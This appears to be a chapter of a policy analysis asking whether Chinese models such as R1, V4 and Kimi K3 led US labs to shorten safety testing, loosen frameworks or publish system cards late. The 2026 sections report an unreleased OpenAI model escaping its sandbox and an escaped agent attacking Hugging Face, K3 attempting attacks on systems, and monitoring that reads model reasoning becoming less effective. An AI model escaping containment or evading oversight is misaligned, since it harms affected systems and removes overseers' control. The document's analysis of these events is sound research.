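The administration was therefore inconsistent about how urgent the race was. It told the states that their AI laws could make the country lose its lead over China, and in the same months it approved hundreds of thousands of advanced chips for Chinese companies. Chips contribute far more directly to a follower's progress than a California safety law does. If the administration had been setting policy out of fear of losing the lead, it should have been strictest about chips.

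## Safety testing and safety commitments at the leading labs after R1

The Trump administration wanted American labs to move fast and did not require them to test their models, so in 2025 each lab decided how long to test a model before releasing it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had promised governments that they would test their strongest models and publish the results, but no American law required them to keep these promises. In the months after R1, some labs gave testers fewer days, published safety reports late or loosened their promises. But most of these practices had started before R1, and insiders who explained them mainly cited competition from other American companies.

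### From months of testing to days

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups "just days" to check new models for dangers. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the tests, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, but only days for o3, according to The Decoder's summary of the story, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* said this was the time to be more cautious, not less.

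Testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). A one-week test would probably have missed them.

The newspaper's sources also criticized OpenAI's methods. The company had committed to testing how dangerous a model becomes when someone trains it further for a harmful purpose, such as developing a biological weapon. This takes special data and outside experts, and OpenAI had done it only with older, weaker models. Its safety report on o3-mini included such a result for GPT-4o but not for newer models. OpenAI also had testers examine checkpoints, which are versions of a model that it was still changing. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

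OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automated tests had sped up the work. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Four days after the newspaper's story, OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve reasoning models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests had to keep up.

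A company that releases a model every two months cannot test each one for six months, so it has a real reason, unrelated to rivals, to shorten its tests. But automated tests check for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and the late discoveries in GPT-4 suggest that people need time to find others. OpenAI promised to continue "deep dives" by experts but set no minimum length for them.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, said it had "relatively little time" to test OpenAI's o3 and less than it had for o1, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. METR's comparison is useful because the same organization tested models from just before and just after R1, but it covers only two models.

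Testers may have had so little time with the final version of o3 because Altman decided in April to release it separately from GPT-5 after all. The hurry was not due to an early launch, since o3 came out later than OpenAI had first promised.

Most of the drop in OpenAI's safety testing time, from six months for GPT-4 to a few days, had happened at least eight months before R1. OpenAI rushed its tests of GPT-4o in May 2024, according to Windows Central, and staff reportedly had about a week to finish them. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on keeping AI systems under human control, left that month and said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

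### Late and missing safety reports

A lab normally publishes its system card on the day it releases a model, so that outsiders can see what the tests found before large numbers of people use it. The three labs did not always do so, either before or after R1:

| Model | Lab | Release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | February 2024 | With the model |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | Almost three months later |
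| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | With the model |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | September 2024 | With the model |
| **R1** | **DeepSeek** | **January 2025** | |
| o3-mini | OpenAI | January 2025 | With the model |
| Deep research | OpenAI | February 2025 | About three weeks later |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | With the model |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | With the model |
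| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 2025 | About three weeks later |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | April 2025 | None |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | With the model |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | With the model |

OpenAI said it had tested its deep research tool before the launch. It first offered the tool only to subscribers of its $200-a-month plan, and published the system card on the day it gave other paying customers access.

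Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro an experimental release and said it would publish the model card once the model was generally available. This was a weak excuse, because the public could already use the model. When the card appeared, outside experts complained that it contained little about tests for dangerous abilities. Google had used the "experimental" label in the same way in December 2024, when it released Gemini 2.0 Flash without a card.

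OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 needed no system card because it was not a frontier model. The argument has some merit, since the more capable o3 came out two days later with a full card. But OpenAI alone decides which of its models count as frontier. The day after it released GPT-4.1, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release" and listed deep research among the models for which it had done so.

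Late and missing safety reports became somewhat more common after R1, but there were too few cases to prove a trend, and the longest delay came before R1. Anthropic published on time throughout, though its chief executive, Amodei, had warned about China more loudly than any other lab leader. Fear of a close follower was therefore not enough by itself to make a lab publish late.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

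OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, for instance by helping someone produce a known biological weapon, and "Critical" if it could open up entirely new routes. Under the framework, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk from a High model before releasing it, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

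When OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025, it added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the level of risk in the world has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

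This clause is the clearest sign in any OpenAI document from 2025 that the company expected competitors to put pressure on its safety rules. OpenAI did not name DeepSeek or any other company, but the condition fits an open-weight follower particularly well because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. A Chinese open-weight model with High abilities would therefore meet the condition almost automatically.

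The clause rests on the reasoning that safeguards achieve little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere, which OpenAI later applied to gpt-oss. If every lab follows this reasoning, standards may sink toward those of the least careful developer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces ratings from summer 2025 in which no company earned more than a D for its preparations against extreme risks, and DeepSeek scored zero. The clause requires OpenAI to stay above the rival's level, which prevents a complete collapse in standards but still permits a large drop.

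Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, criticized the clause. Critics also objected that OpenAI had stopped requiring tests of whether a model could spread disinformation. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through other rules, such as its limits on political campaigning. An outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the whole framework weak because it does not define how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

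Other labs made similar exceptions at about the same time. Google DeepMind wrote in its revised framework of February 4, 2025, that its use of the safeguards might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. The framework came out only two weeks after R1, so Google had probably drafted much of the text earlier. Anthropic had gone further in October 2024.

### Anthropic's stricter safeguards and weaker promise

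Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), took effect three months before R1. It publicly commits the company not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk "below acceptable levels". The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated this commitment word for word in May, four months after R1.

That month Anthropic also activated its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for the first time, when it released Claude Opus 4. They include classifiers, programs that scan questions and answers and block those that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) later explained that when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, it had applied the safeguards as a precaution. It did so without waiting for other companies, and judged the cost reasonable.

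However, Anthropic had relaxed one of the safeguards eight days before activating them. It no longer had to protect its model weights against theft by sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees. It argued that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little risk. Its explanation did not mention competitors. The reasoning is plausible, but the timing suggests that Anthropic was lowering a standard it would soon have to meet.

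The bigger change came on February 24, 2026, thirteen months after R1, when Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. It gave three reasons. First, tests were too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, but laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out before the results came in. Second, the "anti-regulatory political climate" had made government help unlikely. Third, no company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as protecting weights against the most capable state hackers.

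These reasons rested on an argument about competition, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes in its introduction. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure, which the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called an oversimplification but not wrong.

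In an appendix to the new policy, Anthropic makes its commitment to delay depend on the size of its lead. The appendix covers models that could do or greatly speed up the work of large teams of top researchers. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay until it can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its close competitors have strong safeguards, it promises to match those safeguards and to delay if necessary. If a close competitor lacks strong safeguards, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

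Anthropic thus stated in writing that it would give up a commitment to wait if a careless follower came close. This agrees with Amodei's argument from April 2025 that a longer lead would leave time for safety. But the appendix refers to Anthropic's lead over every other company, which OpenAI or Google would normally end long before DeepSeek could.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, showed that the old promise also had exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any case in which another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also have urged the US government to act.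 Its policy therefore allowed it to relax safeguards because of a rival before R1 caused concern in the United States.

Williams and Freund disliked the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy at first but came to see it more favorably. They pointed out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, and they thought an honest policy was better than a promise the company would not keep. The old rules had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because doing so could trigger a costly pause. However, a pause would have been a powerful public warning, and other companies might use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

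They also noted that protecting weights against theft by foreign governments was now only a recommendation for the whole industry. If China stole a leading model's weights, it could close the gap with the United States overnight. Anthropic planned ambitious security research projects instead, but it did not promise that they would succeed.

### Chinese pressure or American rivalry

The table below compares each change with the same lab's earlier conduct, and with the rivals that the lab or its staff mentioned:

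| Change after R1 | Earlier conduct | Rivals mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tests o3 in days | Rushed tests of GPT-4o in May 2024 | Meta, Google and xAI |
| OpenAI publishes the deep research card late | A longer delay for GPT-4o | None |
| Google publishes the Gemini 2.5 Pro card late | No card for the experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash in December 2024 | None |
| OpenAI publishes no card for GPT-4.1 | None for GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 | None |
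| OpenAI adds its clause about rivals | No such clause | "Another frontier AI developer" |
| Anthropic drops the promise to pause | Exceptions in 2023 and October 2024 | "Competitors", without names |

The Financial Times story is the only case in which insiders named particular companies. According to The Decoder, the newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, and City AM listed the same three. Investing.com and TechBriefly mentioned DeepSeek in their summaries. All four outlets were retelling the same story, so they are not independent sources, and the two that mentioned DeepSeek may have added it as background.

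OpenAI had a motive to blame China for shorter tests, since a month earlier it had cited the narrowing American lead when it asked the White House for relief from state laws. It did not blame DeepSeek. This is only weak evidence that DeepSeek was not the cause, because the company denied that its testing had become worse and so had no need for an excuse. The anonymous testers' list of American rivals is more informative, because they had less reason to protect the company or please Washington.

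Rivalry among American labs is the main competing explanation because it was older and closer than their rivalry with Chinese labs, and falling behind in it would do a lab more harm. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference in May 2024, when no Chinese lab was putting comparable pressure on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out three weeks before o3, whereas Chinese models have usually trailed American ones by months. An American bank that won't send its customers' data to China can easily switch from OpenAI to Google or Anthropic. The American labs also compete for the same investors and researchers.

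The products involved also suggest that DeepSeek was not the main source of pressure. If it had been, OpenAI should have been most careless with gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released partly to compete with Chinese ones. Instead, OpenAI postponed gpt-oss for extra safety work and ran the kind of check that its testers had missed in April. Deep research and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose reports came late, competed mainly with other American products. But the special risk of open weights may have made OpenAI more careful with gpt-oss whatever its rivals were doing.

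R1 could still have had an indirect effect. DeepSeek published its training method, which Meta and xAI could use, so the release may have strengthened OpenAI's domestic rivals too. It also gave Washington another argument against regulation, and Anthropic later cited the political climate as a reason for weakening its promise. A list of the rivals that a company mentions would not capture either effect.

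Internal launch records would be the best evidence of whether DeepSeek or domestic rivalry led labs to shorten safety testing. If a lab had fixed a testing schedule and then shortened it in the last week of January 2025, before any American rival launched a comparable model, DeepSeek would be the likely cause. Domestic rivalry would be more likely if the cuts followed launches by Google or Anthropic. Without such records, outsiders can check whether testing times fell after Chinese releases that came when American labs were launching few competing models. R1 is a partial test of this kind because it suddenly narrowed the gap between Chinese and American labs. The public record shows a decline in safety practice that had begun in 2024, but no equally sudden change after R1.

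### Delays and outside reviews in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, its most important model, which was still in development. It announced on August 7 that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI expanded its tests and stopped any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. It said its safety framework required the slowdown. So the framework, which critics had called weak in 2025, did restrain the company once a model came near its highest threshold.

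An unreleased model had also escaped from its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from outside systems. On August 18, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and the evidence about Astra's hacking abilities.

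The delay to Astra was short. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was the company's first to reach the Critical threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards and had released the model as GPT-6 Astra by September 8, about a month after it announced the slowdown.

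OpenAI then held back its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. On September 28 Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorized behavior. The decision was more than a gesture, because holding back a finished model gives competitors time to catch up, though it was also useful for OpenAI to look responsible the day before AI executives were due to meet Trump.

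These delays do not fit the idea that a close follower always makes a leader hurry, since OpenAI slowed down only weeks after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. An escaped model and dangerous test results evidently mattered more to OpenAI that summer than the size of its lead. The delays also do not show that having a close follower made OpenAI slow down, because OpenAI gave its own models' behavior as the reason.

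The labs also began to publish more about the risks of models they use internally, which a system card published at release can miss. Anthropic's new policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months that covers the overall danger from its models and its reasons for continuing. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes keeping models in sandboxes during research and monitoring them closely when the company's own staff use them. Some of this openness is now required by law, since California, New York and the European Union have begun to require safety frameworks from frontier developers.

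Outsiders also gained more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of whether AI agents inside the companies could escape human control. Their joint participation suggests that rivals can raise standards together when none of them has to go first. METR (2026) also reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, although Anthropic's policy did not yet require an outside review. METR then published an updated review that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes to the public text.

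These reviews still depend heavily on the labs' cooperation. Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out, and that it must accept an independent review only in narrow circumstances. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust that helps oversee it the power to request outside reviews. In July it narrowed access to its complete Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, because some of the information was too sensitive to share widely.

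Testing has also become harder. Safety teams often look for misbehavior by reading a model's written reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in September 2026 that this method was becoming less effective, according to Fortune (2026). A week of testing may therefore reveal less about a model in late 2026 than it did when the o3 testers complained.

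## Two later Chinese releases: DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3

Two releases in 2026 suggest that the American reaction to a Chinese model depends on more than how close it comes to the best American models. DeepSeek's V4 came out in April, about eight months behind those models, and drew little reaction. Kimi K3, released in July by the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, was only weeks behind by some estimates, and it set off a fierce argument in Washington. Yet neither release hurt American chip shares nearly as much as R1 had.

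### V4 and its eight-month gap

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on April 24, 2026, fifteen months after R1. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as R1, and anyone can download it. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $30 and Anthropic $25, as Gordon reported in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (2026).

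DeepSeek wrote that V4 trailed the best models by three to six months. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing office, put the gap at about eight months. Judged only by the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the gap would have looked like two months.

In CAISI's statistical model, each AI model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were roughly 13 times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

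The size of the gap varied greatly from test to test:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | 96% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 32% |

V4 did worst on three tests that DeepSeek had left out of its report. CAISI keeps the PortBench tasks secret, so no lab can train on them. CAISI also committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, which makes its estimate of an eight-month lag more trustworthy than DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months.

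### Why V4 caused no panic

The largest share price moves that Gordon reported were in Hong Kong. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's AI chips, gained 10% because DeepSeek had adapted V4 to run on them. Two of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Knowledge Atlas (better known as Z.ai), lost more than 9%. The following Monday, the stock markets of South Korea and Taiwan, where chipmakers make up a large part of the market, reached record highs.

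Analysts gave several reasons in a Reuters report that the Deccan Herald published. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia thought V4 had followed "a rather predictable path", and that share prices already reflected that investors expected new competitors. Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a consultant on China, said the "wow factor" had come the year before. DeepSeek also no longer stood out among Chinese labs, several of which had models about as good as V4.

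The political reaction was mild too, though it included calls for tougher measures against China. Three fellows assessed the release in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). Chris McGuire argued that the American lead was holding at about seven months, that this showed export controls were working, and that closing their loopholes could stretch the lead to years. Jessica Brandt wanted sanctions on companies that distill American models. Horowitz, who at the time of R1's release had doubted the value of moving first, thought that which country put AI to use fastest would matter more than which had the best model.

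McGuire wanted tighter export controls because a Chinese model had not come close, whereas Amodei had wanted them in January 2025 because one had. Both positions are coherent, but together they suggest that the size of the gap has little influence on whether people support export controls.

The day before V4 came out, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Chinese developers of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless. Enforcement would be difficult. In PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared finding unauthorized distillation among legitimate requests to looking for needles in a haystack.

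In June a panel of several government agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying listed firms without a license. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

DeepSeek V4 was further behind the leading US models than R1 had been, and it was also less surprising, so we can't tell from V4 whether the larger gap or the lack of surprise kept people calm. Kimi K3 is more informative because it was close to the leading US models.

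### How good K3 was

Moonshot AI released K3 on July 16, 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model so far, although Moonshot did not release the weights until July 27 (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). For each token, K3 uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", specialized parts of the network, so it is cheaper to run than its size suggests.

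K3 was still expensive for a Chinese model. Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens of output, while DeepSeek by then charged $0.87 for V4. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest widely available model at the time, cost $50, so K3 offered a far smaller discount than R1 had.

Press accounts differ on which American models K3 beat. Gordon (2026) wrote in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that, by Moonshot's account, K3 had "substantially outperformed" OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), uses those words about one test, in which models had up to 24 hours to speed up programs that run on AI chips. Moonshot wrote that K3's overall performance "still trails" Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but claimed that K3 was ahead of the other models it had tested, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

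Moonshot's scores fall between these two accounts. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on six of eight coding benchmarks and Fable 5 on three, although one of the eight is Moonshot's own benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, K3 scored 43.5%, just below GPT-5.6 Sol's 44.5% and well below Fable 5's 53.3%. Fable 5's scores may be slightly low, because on some tests Anthropic's weaker Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Fable 5 refused.

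Independent rankings supported the modest version of the claim. Lawfare reported that K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index and second on the Vals index. In blind comparisons on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for building the visible part of websites. K3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's general text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

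### A gap of weeks, or of months

K3 beat Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June. On this basis, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared America's "commanding lead" gone. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks", and also cited a new Alibaba model as evidence.

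But K3 trailed the strongest American models in tests of hacking ability. On July 23, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome was being able to run any code. The strongest American models achieved this with 20 of the flaws on average, and K3 with none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models got through 28.5 steps on average.

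According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), AISI had already estimated that two earlier Chinese models, V4 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that K3's results fit that pattern. So K3 was weeks behind in much everyday coding and probably months behind in hacking. CAISI and AISI also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to attack systems. A follower that releases models with weaker safeguards can therefore add to the danger even while it is well behind.

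### What markets did

On Friday, July 17, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC fell by 7%, even though it had just reported a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit. SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, lost 9%, and Nvidia was down 1.2% by 2 p.m. in New York. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) reports these figures and notes that investors were already selling chip shares before K3 came out. Some of the decline would probably have happened without the release.

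Even Taboga's higher figure for Nvidia's fall, 4.6%, is only about a quarter of its fall after R1. Of the companies Gordon listed, Z.ai fell the most, by almost 30% in Hong Kong. As with V4, investors seem to have decided that the new model threatened other Chinese labs most, since they sell the closest substitutes.

### Sacks, Kratsios and the charges against Moonshot

David Sacks, who still advised the White House from outside, said K3 showed "how you lose the AI race". He was warning about US regulation, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows how you lose the AI race*. He could point to the government's recent restrictions on the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but he had also blamed regulation for R1, when there was hardly any. Others also drew their own lessons from K3. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, and the AI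 researcher Gary Marcus asked what American companies had gained from spending $1 trillion.

The government publicly accused Moonshot of misconduct on July 22, six days after the release. Kratsios wrote on X that the company had obtained servers with Nvidia's GB300, a chip the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms, and had used more of these chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also accused it of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale and switching its methods of access to avoid detection. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot has not disclosed which chips it used.

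Kratsios presented no evidence that Moonshot had trained K3 on Fable 5's outputs, and researchers disagreed about whether the company had had enough time (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, less than seven weeks before K3 came out, which is very little time to build a model of K3's size around another model's outputs. But labs often add such data in the last stage of training, which can be short, and Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of distilling its earlier models. OpenAI's cofounder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been trained on outputs from OpenAI's.

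If K3 owes little to Fable 5, Moonshot could keep pace even if it lost all access to American models.

### The fight over a ban

Some officials wanted to keep Chinese models out of the American market altogether, as they had tried to do in 2025. That year the government considered putting Chinese labs on the Entity List, issuing a security warning, making companies that host Chinese models liable for breaches, and using supply-chain rules against them. Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped all four efforts, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). By July 2026 some of these opponents had left, and K3 revived the idea.

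Sacks opposed it, writing that the leading closed labs wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". A source close to the administration told Axios that these labs or their allies proposed a ban on open-source models every three to five months. Brockman said he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese models. If the source is right, some American labs responded to a close follower by trying to keep it out of their market, which they could do without speeding up research or reducing testing.

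Other companies defended open models, and 25 of them, including Nvidia, signed a letter in late July. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed and that none of the signers sold access to a closed frontier model. Both camps were defending their business. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to anyone who runs a model, whoever made it.

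The commentary *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) revived the "Sputnik moment" comparison of January 2025 but opposed a ban. It argued that developers elsewhere would keep using K3, so a ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage without removing the danger, and could damage safety talks with Beijing. It also cited Hugging Face's use of a Chinese open model to help defend itself when OpenAI's escaped agent attacked it the month the commentary appeared. A ban would still have reduced the risk that American companies come to depend on models with hidden flaws.

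Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposed testing every model, American or Chinese, for risks such as help with bioweapons and loss of human control, and admitting only those that pass. It treats a close follower as a reason for more safety rules at home, the opposite of the lesson Sacks drew.

In the end the administration imposed no bans. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), it would support open models, including ordinary distillation, but treat secret, industrial-scale distillation as theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened offenders with sanctions and placement on the Entity List. An August framework for testing new models explicitly exempted open models once a company had released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

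By November, officials had still not punished any Chinese AI company over its models, Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). They were discussing a milder step, requiring companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support. Chinese models were widely used by then. The three most used models on OpenRouter in October were Chinese, and a US government website had used one from Alibaba to help people search proposed regulations.

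K3 may have had more effect on chip policy. Kratsios said Moonshot had used banned chips in Thailand, and the export rule of November 2026 covered Thailand and four other countries, though that rule had other likely causes.

### Three percent or nine months

Estimates of the gap diverged further in the autumn. In October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 3%, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

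These two claims are compatible, because Bloomberg Intelligence compared scores at one point in time, while Ahmed was forecasting what chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could do to Chinese labs.

A small percentage gap in scores can also mean a lag of many months. R1 scored 5% below o3 on Epoch AI's index, but at the pace of progress then, it was more than six months behind. The percentage depends partly on where the scale starts. If Epoch AI added 100 points to every model's score, R1 would be 3% below o3 but still the same number of months behind. On easy tests, where every good model scores above 90%, a large gap in ability makes almost no difference to the scores, as with V4 on the mathematics tests.

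Percentage estimates of the American lead also differ. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in March 2026, and Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9% two months later. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models matched foreign ones in basic abilities but were weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. CAISI's findings on V4 were similar.

For safety, measuring the gap in months is more useful than measuring it in percentage points, because a leader that wants to test a model for longer needs time to do so.

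### Closeness and surprise

Comparing each release with what people had expected measures surprise independently of how they reacted afterward. Before R1, American companies believed they were two years ahead. V4 was about as far behind as experts had estimated. K3 approached the best American models about six months earlier than many observers, including Amodei, had expected a Chinese model to do so.

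R1 was therefore the biggest surprise, K3 a smaller one and V4 hardly one at all, and the market reactions follow the same order. Closeness to the leading American models explains the reactions less well. K3 was at least roughly as close as R1 had been, yet Nvidia lost far less. Three cases are too few to settle the matter, and price, which Taboga stressed, is another possible explanation.

Politicians reacted differently from investors. After R1, their loudest demand was for American companies to go faster. After K3, Sacks repeated that demand, but the government put more effort into accusing and threatening Moonshot. By then officials had an explanation for China's progress that did not depend on American labs having been slow.

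| | R1 (January 2025) | V4 (April 2026) | K3 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | About two and a half months behind o1 on Epoch AI's index | About eight months, according to CAISI | Weeks in general rankings, probably months in hacking |
| Surprise | Large: Americans had assumed a two-year lead | Small: the gap was about as expected | Medium: about six months early |
| Market move | Nvidia −17% | SMIC +10%, two Chinese rivals down more than 9% | TSMC −7%, SoftBank −9%, Nvidia −1.2% by mid-afternoon, with chip shares already falling |
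| Calls for speed | Many, from Trump, Sacks, Wang and OpenAI | Few, mainly to put AI to use faster | Sacks, against regulation in the United States |
| Calls for controls | Amodei, Hawley and the House committee | McGuire on chips, Brandt and Kratsios on distillation | Kratsios and Bessent on distillation, others for a ban on Chinese models |

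## Oversight and talks with China in 2026, when the gap was small

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models, and two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. By December six American companies had promised to hire outside safety auditors. During these months, Chinese models came closer to American ones than ever before. That the government restricted American labs while the gap was so small suggests that a close follower doesn't always push a leader to cut corners on safety.

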